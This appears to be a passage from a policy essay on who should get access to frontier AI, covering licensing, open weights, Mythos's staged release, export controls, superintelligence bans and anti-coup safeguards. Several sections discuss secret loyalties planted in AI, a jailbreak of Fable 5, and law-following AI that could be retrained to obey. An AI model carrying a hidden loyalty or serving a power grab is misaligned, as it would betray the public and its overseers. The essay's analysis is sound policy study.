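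EFF did like one part of SB 1047, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and offered to support the bill if lawmakers rewrote it around the cluster. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) warned that SB 1047 could harm open-source developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

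EFF still holds this position. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a congressional subcommittee on EFF's behalf that companies should be free to release models "without the need to ask the government for permission". He argued that the government could deal with the new security risks by hardening its own computers. Hardening is a good defense against hacking, since people can repair software, but it does nothing about a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Companies also wouldn't have to release their models, so one could still keep its best AI for its own executives. Public computing would do more to spread access, if a state paid for enough of it.

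### The case for licences and watched clusters

A company can take down a model on its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models also have much weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible military or terrorist uses.

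Licensing would let a regulator stop a dangerous model before release. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory third-party testing, after which governments could block a model for its abilities in hacking, biological weapons or self-improvement, or for the risk that people lose control of it. To license a model, a regulator has to know it exists. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so advocates want cloud companies to check who rents them.

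Whether these checks amount to mass surveillance depends on their purpose. Training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold would take ten thousand chips about a month, and very few customers rent that many. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A check for secret training could therefore leave nearly everyone alone, but a check for misuse would have to identify ordinary users and perhaps record their questions. EFF's objection is much stronger against checks for misuse.

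Even the narrow version would tend to expand. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. The regulator would have to lower the threshold and monitor many more customers, or accept that it would miss some training. Requiring officials to get a warrant to see customer records would limit the harm in either case.

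Licences can also protect the companies that already lead. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. EFF made this argument about SB 1047, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licensing. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by exempting small developers. But open-weight developers of any size can't promise that users won't remove a model's safeguards, so a licence that required that promise would in effect ban open weights at the frontier.

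### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the gap for GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Between January and May, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months across all abilities. The tests differ, so these figures don't establish whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

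For supporters of restriction, the gap means that holding back a closed model gains months rather than years, which is valuable if somebody uses the time to prepare. But an American licence can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, and restrictions may make that company's products more attractive. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and describes the release as a response. Building a model takes months, so the order can't have caused Z.ai to build this one, but it may have affected the timing of the release and certainly helped the marketing.

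Supporters of open models take a short gap to mean that the public is never far behind the powerful. This is reassuring only while progress is fairly steady, because even a short lead becomes much more valuable once AI speeds up the leader's research. Epoch AI also compares open models only with closed ones that companies have announced or released, so insiders using a secret model could be further ahead. And the gap will stay short only if a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, keep giving away their best models.

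### Sharing each capability with different people

Forethought's coup report rejects the choice between releasing everything and locking it up. It would share each capability according to the harm it could do:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking and defending computers | First the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the armed forces, then many more |
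| Doing AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors, so that nobody can plant a secret loyalty the others can't detect |
| Planning strategy | Nearly everyone. If that would be too dangerous, then employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

The only arrangement Forethought strongly opposes is giving a dangerous capability to a single actor. If nobody is supposed to have access, it wants safeguards that no insider can bypass, because otherwise a ban on use would favour whoever broke it.

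Sharing access adds risk because every extra institution could leak. If each of ten institutions had an independent 2% chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 18%. The damage depends on what the developer shares. An auditor who uses a model on the developer's servers can leak a password, which the developer can cancel, but not the weights. The developers' own security may be the bigger weakness. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, says AI companies couldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

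### One national project or several

Better security is one of the main arguments for merging the leading developers into a single government-backed project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several separate ones on three counts.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling all the chips could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the model or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Slowing down would also be politically harder if the project had been created to beat China.

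A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones.

The clearest difference between a single project and several competing ones is how concentrated power would be. A single project would have no Western competitor able to examine its models and expose wrongdoing, and no commercial reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the president. The government could add some safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But a monopoly would share its models only as long as its leaders kept to that policy, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought has seen no plan that would stop a very powerful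 project from ignoring its own rules.

Forethought concludes that a merger would probably be harmful, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many others in the field believe. Someone who put that risk at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for less racing. Even then, a merger would help only if it didn't speed up China's AI development, and Forethought expects that it would.

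There are also options between spreading and restricting access. A national project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Or the government could leave the companies separate and require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. This would limit the company's lead without eliminating it.

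### Who should get a model that finds software flaws

Mythos was a practical test of these positions. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, AISI measured one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. A model that finds flaws helps whoever uses it first, because the same flaw can be repaired or exploited. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from the public and gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems. Forethought also recommends this kind of staged release for hacking abilities.

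The length of the head start matters a great deal. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws and defenders repair a fifth of the remaining ones each month. After one month, 800 are left, and after six months, roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up, about 260 are left. A six-month head start therefore prevents most of the damage but not all of it, and it would be much less useful if repairs were slow.

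Repairing the code isn't enough either, because users have to install the update, and a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before they do. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Guariglia wants the government to shorten the delay between a fix's publication and its installation, known as the patch gap, by updating its systems promptly and retiring software nobody maintains.

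Access should go first to the people who can fix software flaws: maintainers of widely used software, including volunteers, and operators of hospitals, banks and power grids. It is harder to decide whether to include intelligence agencies. Forethought would include the armed forces, which need to secure their weapons, but Guariglia points out that agencies also use flaws for spying. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw called EternalBlue secret, and hostile states and criminals later exploited it. The sensible compromise is to give such agencies early access on condition that they report what they find to whoever can fix it. Forethought's proposal that several parties monitor all defensive use would help enforce that condition.

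It is even less clear who should choose the recipients. At first Anthropic chose them, without any public rules. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most capable models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But Just Security warns that the NSA can secretly decide which models are covered, and that the government and a developer could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely.

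On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

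The order was the first use of export controls on an AI model. Writing for EFF, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that it was arbitrary because the government left rival models with similar abilities alone. Their claim that Mythos's abilities were "hardly a new feat" is weaker, given AISI's results. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, says the shutdown hurt the people defending computer systems. On 26 June, the department let about 100 vetted American companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls completely four days later.

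The White House kept its influence over access. It had OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers, and by July the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Officials called participation voluntary. In September the White House told American developers to stop giving AISI their unreleased models, then reversed itself in October after British lobbying. Forethought wants foreign safety institutes, among other outsiders, to have access because they don't answer to the American president. As of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered.

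Neither arrangement is satisfactory. A company that picks the recipients has commercial interests and doesn't answer to voters, while an administration can use access to reward friends and punish critics, as EFF believes it did with Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the government was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. A good law would specify which kinds of defenders get access first, require written reasons for refusals, set a date when restricted access ends, and let a court review the decision. A regulator could still act quickly in an emergency, but would have to justify its decision afterwards.

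### A ban on superintelligence

Some people would rather nobody built the most dangerous systems. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a much weaker superintelligence accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

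If a ban on superintelligence worked, nobody would have to decide who gets it. Someone would still have to decide who gets models below the ban's capability limit, and Mythos shows that a model can be dangerous to release long before it outperforms people at nearly everything. Open-weight developers would also have time to reach the limit. That might close the gap between the public and the leading companies, which would make a coup harder, but anyone could then download whatever hacking or biological abilities the ban still allowed.

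A ban would need much the same monitoring as a licence, including checks on who rents large clusters, and EFF's questions about who may see the records would also apply. Cheating would matter more under a ban, because a government that secretly kept training while everyone else stopped could end up with the only superintelligence in the world. Inspectors would therefore need access to military and intelligence data centres, and some would have to work for someone other than the government they were inspecting.

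## Measures both camps can support

Inspectors who don't answer to the government they inspect would be useful even without a ban on superintelligence. Both camps could also support laws that limit domestic surveillance, AI systems that refuse illegal orders, government purchasing from several independent suppliers, and protection for whistleblowers. Surveillance law is the only one of these measures on which groups from both camps have clearly signed the same demand. Agreement on the others is inferred from what each camp has said separately.

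Each measure should restrain developers as well as governments, since the camps disagree about which is more dangerous. It should also keep working if a president ignores the law, because that is when people would need it most.

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Does it work if a president ignores the law? | Which camp does it serve better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on surveillance | Hardly | Poorly | Digital-rights groups |
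| AI that refuses illegal orders | Yes, if a law requires it | Yes, until someone retrains the AI | Catastrophic-risk thinkers |
| Several suppliers | Yes, by limiting what each controls | For a while | Catastrophic-risk thinkers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Partly | Catastrophic-risk thinkers, as Congress has drafted it |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | Only if the president can't dismiss them | Catastrophic-risk thinkers |

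### Limits on buying and searching data

A 1986 privacy law bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies. It doesn't mention data brokers, which barely existed then. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that a company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can then sell it to the government.

The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which senators from both parties introduced in March, would stop federal agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant. Agencies would also need a warrant to read Americans' communications collected under Section 702, except in emergencies (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*, 2026). In return, the bill would renew Section 702 for four years.

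Congress has come close to closing the loophole before. The House once agreed to close it, without objection, in an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in 2024 it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the Senate stopped. Montana closed the loophole for its own state agencies in 2025. The new federal bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Supporters of Section 702 are trying to renew the programme without it through this year's defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), although the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the bill's sponsors, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

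Organisations from both camps signed Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), a letter that 133 organisations sent to congressional leaders in March. The signatories include the ACLU, Access Now, Amnesty International USA, CDT and EPIC, along with three groups concerned with AI safety, the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI. They asked Congress not to renew Section 702 until agencies needed a court order to buy any data that they would need a court order to seize. EFF did not sign the letter, but it made the same request in a separate letter in November.

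The March letter is about privacy and civil liberties and doesn't mention coups or entrenchment. However, *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, presents the bill as a way to avoid concentrated power because AI surveillance could be "very difficult to reverse once established". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) also backs the bill. Lee's office lists mostly privacy and civil-liberties groups as endorsers, and no AI-safety groups.

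Intelligence officials warn that letting Section 702 lapse endangers lives, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. These are reasons to keep the programme, but they don't justify searching its data for information about Americans without a warrant. In 2023 the programme's main watchdog reported that agencies had not shown such searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall.

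The bill would require agencies to get a warrant before compelling a company to hand over someone's chatbot records, but it does little to restrain developers. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a company could still volunteer data other than location. Nothing in the bill would stop a developer from analysing its own users.

A president who ignored the law could also keep buying data secretly, and EFF itself cites the government's "willingness to do illegal spying". But rules do change how agencies behave when agency leaders accept them. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications under Section 702 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. They rose to 7,413 in 2025, an increase of about a third, which the government called slight.

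The law would do more good before a crisis, because a would-be ruler could not inherit files that agencies had never bought. But brokers would still have the data, and such a ruler could seize it. EFF's proposed privacy law would restrict what companies collect, so it would protect people better against both threats.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

A law-following AI refuses illegal orders, and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, and could therefore commit crimes as well as experts can. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, explains that the proposal borrows from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. An accountant who commits fraud on an employer's orders is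 still responsible for it, and an AI agent would have a similar duty to refuse.

Developers would train the agent to recognise and refuse illegal orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for verifying that the training has worked before the agent gets any government power.

The proposal to build AI agents that refuse unlawful orders addresses the fear that AI will replace officials who might refuse them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists reasons an official may resist an unlawful order, including legal protection against being fired for refusing and the risk of prosecution under a later president for obeying. An AI agent has no job to lose and no fear of prison, so its developers would have to design it to refuse.

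Law-following AI is still mostly a research programme. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists several difficulties, including how to hold anyone liable for what a government's AI agents do, and "perfect enforcement", in which software punishes every minor breach that a police officer would have overlooked.

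80,000 Hours lists training AI to follow the law among its suggested safeguards, and Forethought also supports it. Digital-rights groups presumably want government software to obey the law too, but they would gain less from it because much of what they oppose is legal. An AI agent that followed Russian law could still have processed Nikolay Glukhin's fine for his cardboard figure. At the Pentagon, a law-following agent would have accepted "all lawful uses", including the analysis of purchased data.

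Laws written for people may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer reading one stranger's public posts does little damage, but an AI agent reading everyone's could profile a whole country without breaking any rule. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to software.

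The most serious doubt about training AI to follow the law is that someone has to interpret the law, and someone can change it. A president's lawyers could write a secret opinion declaring an order legal. If the AI accepted their opinion, it would refuse nothing the president wanted. If it relied on its own reading of the law, its unelected developers would influence how the state interprets its laws. A ruler might also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliamentary approval, and an AI army trained to follow German law might then have obeyed the cabinet.

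Supporters can reply that a president can't change the law alone. Legislators have to pass a statute and judges have to uphold it, and they can refuse, usually in public. Law-following AI would therefore restore part of the check that disappears when machines replace soldiers. Developers could strengthen that check by training the AI to rely on published laws and court rulings, to disregard secret legal opinions, and not to use force while the courts and the president disagree. But that limit on force could help a coup succeed, because an army that waits for a judge would leave plotters who have already taken the capital in control.

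Law-following AI is a safeguard against someone who has to break the law to take power, but not against a ruler who already controls the legislature and the courts. In an established dictatorship, it would enforce the dictator's laws.

A legal requirement to build law-following AI would bind developers, but it would not cover everything they might do. For example, planting a secret loyalty in an AI isn't clearly a crime, so Congress would have to make it one. Law-following AI does better than any of the other measures against a president who ignores the law, because it could refuse illegal orders without waiting for a court order. But anyone who can retrain the AI can train it to stop refusing.

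### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought proposes that armed forces buy AI from several companies, which would make it harder for one person to take control of a whole army through a hidden loyalty in one company's AI. 80,000 Hours also wants contracts between developers and governments that leave no one with too much influence.

Using several suppliers makes a total takeover much less likely but a partial one more likely. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having planted a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is disloyal is 5%. If four suppliers each run a quarter of the force, the chance that all four are disloyal is about 1 in 160,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 19%. Since a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup, the other three quarters would have to be able and willing to stop the disloyal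 one. The suppliers would also have to be independent, because they could share the same flaw if they all built on the same underlying model.

The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers, but that is little evidence of safety unless they run comparable systems that can check or replace one another.

No digital-rights group is known to have endorsed this measure for armies. Some may have some sympathy for it, since EFF supports antitrust enforcement and European groups have complained about dependence on a few companies. But having more suppliers can make surveillance easier, because one company's refusal then matters less. This is the clearest case of a measure that helps against a coup but does little for the people under surveillance, or even harms them.

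Buying AI systems from several companies limits each developer's power over the state. It would also slow down a president who ignored the law, because replacing the systems takes months. But the president's own officials buy them, and they could gradually move all the contracts to the most obedient supplier unless Congress required several suppliers and refused to fund any other arrangement.

### Protection for whistleblowers

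Hidden loyalties and secret surveillance are both vulnerable because someone inside may know about them. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, while the law offered little protection. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that confidentiality agreements kept them silent. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

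The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill.

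California's SB 53 already protects some warnings, but only about dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model might struggle to show that it could cause that much harm, but could more easily call it a specific danger to national security.

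Federal employees have had protection under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, but the Trump administration is considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements in agencies. In response, Virginia Democrats have proposed a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if they are disciplined for violating these agreements (Wagner, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, 2026). Another bill would protect government contractors, including when a federal official orders the retaliation. The House debated the contractor bill on 30 November but postponed the final vote (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026).

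80,000 Hours wants stronger whistleblower protections to make it harder for insiders to conspire. The National Whistleblower Center, which belongs to neither camp, is campaigning for Grassley's bill. Digital-rights groups have good reason to join, since the ACLU and CDT's brief in the Anthropic case used documents that Edward Snowden leaked, but their support for this particular bill is an inference.

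The current draft of the whistleblower bill is less useful to those worried about state abuse of rights. An engineer who learns that an agency is using a model to profile protesters from purchased data may have found neither a crime nor a danger to public safety, so the bill might not protect the engineer for reporting it. Lawmakers could fix this by adding serious threats to constitutional rights to the dangers the bill covers.

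These laws bind developers directly. They are weaker against a president who ignores the law, because that president could fire or prosecute whoever speaks out, and a warning sent to a federal agency may reach the people accused in it. But nobody can take back a disclosure once it reaches Congress or the press, and Kokotajlo's case shows that publicity can help even where the law doesn't. Whistleblowers will become rarer, though, as AI replaces employees.

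### Outside evaluators with real access

Evaluators look for problems that a whistleblower would find only by chance. They need far more access than users of a public chatbot have, both to audit a model for secret loyalties and to examine versions that a company uses but hasn't released.

Evaluators' access to models was precarious in 2026, as shown by the White House's short-lived order against sharing unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute. The law that Amodei proposed in November would require even the most reluctant developers to give evaluators employee-level access, which voluntary arrangements cannot do. Anyone can test open-weight models without permission, as SaferAI did with GLM-5.2, but the weights alone don't reveal how a company trained them.

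In the catastrophic-risk camp, Forethought wants independent auditors, and the Future of Life Institute asked for outside assessors during the AI Act negotiations. In the same negotiations, digital-rights groups asked for impact assessments and public registers of high-risk systems. These serve a similar purpose but cover how agencies use AI. Judging by its opposition to licensing, EFF would probably accept evaluators who publish their findings, but not a regulator who could use those findings to block a release.

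An audit of a model can't show whom an agency is watching with it. Digital-rights groups therefore need evaluators inside agencies too, and those are easier for a president to silence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which in 2023 questioned the value of searching surveillance data for Americans, can no longer issue critical reports because it has been "gutted", as Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it. Evaluators who answer to Congress, the courts or another country would be harder to remove. One such evaluator, an adviser to the secret intelligence court, warned that a 2024 change to Section 702 could make landlords and nearly any business with a Wi-Fi network assist with surveillance. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would repeal the change.
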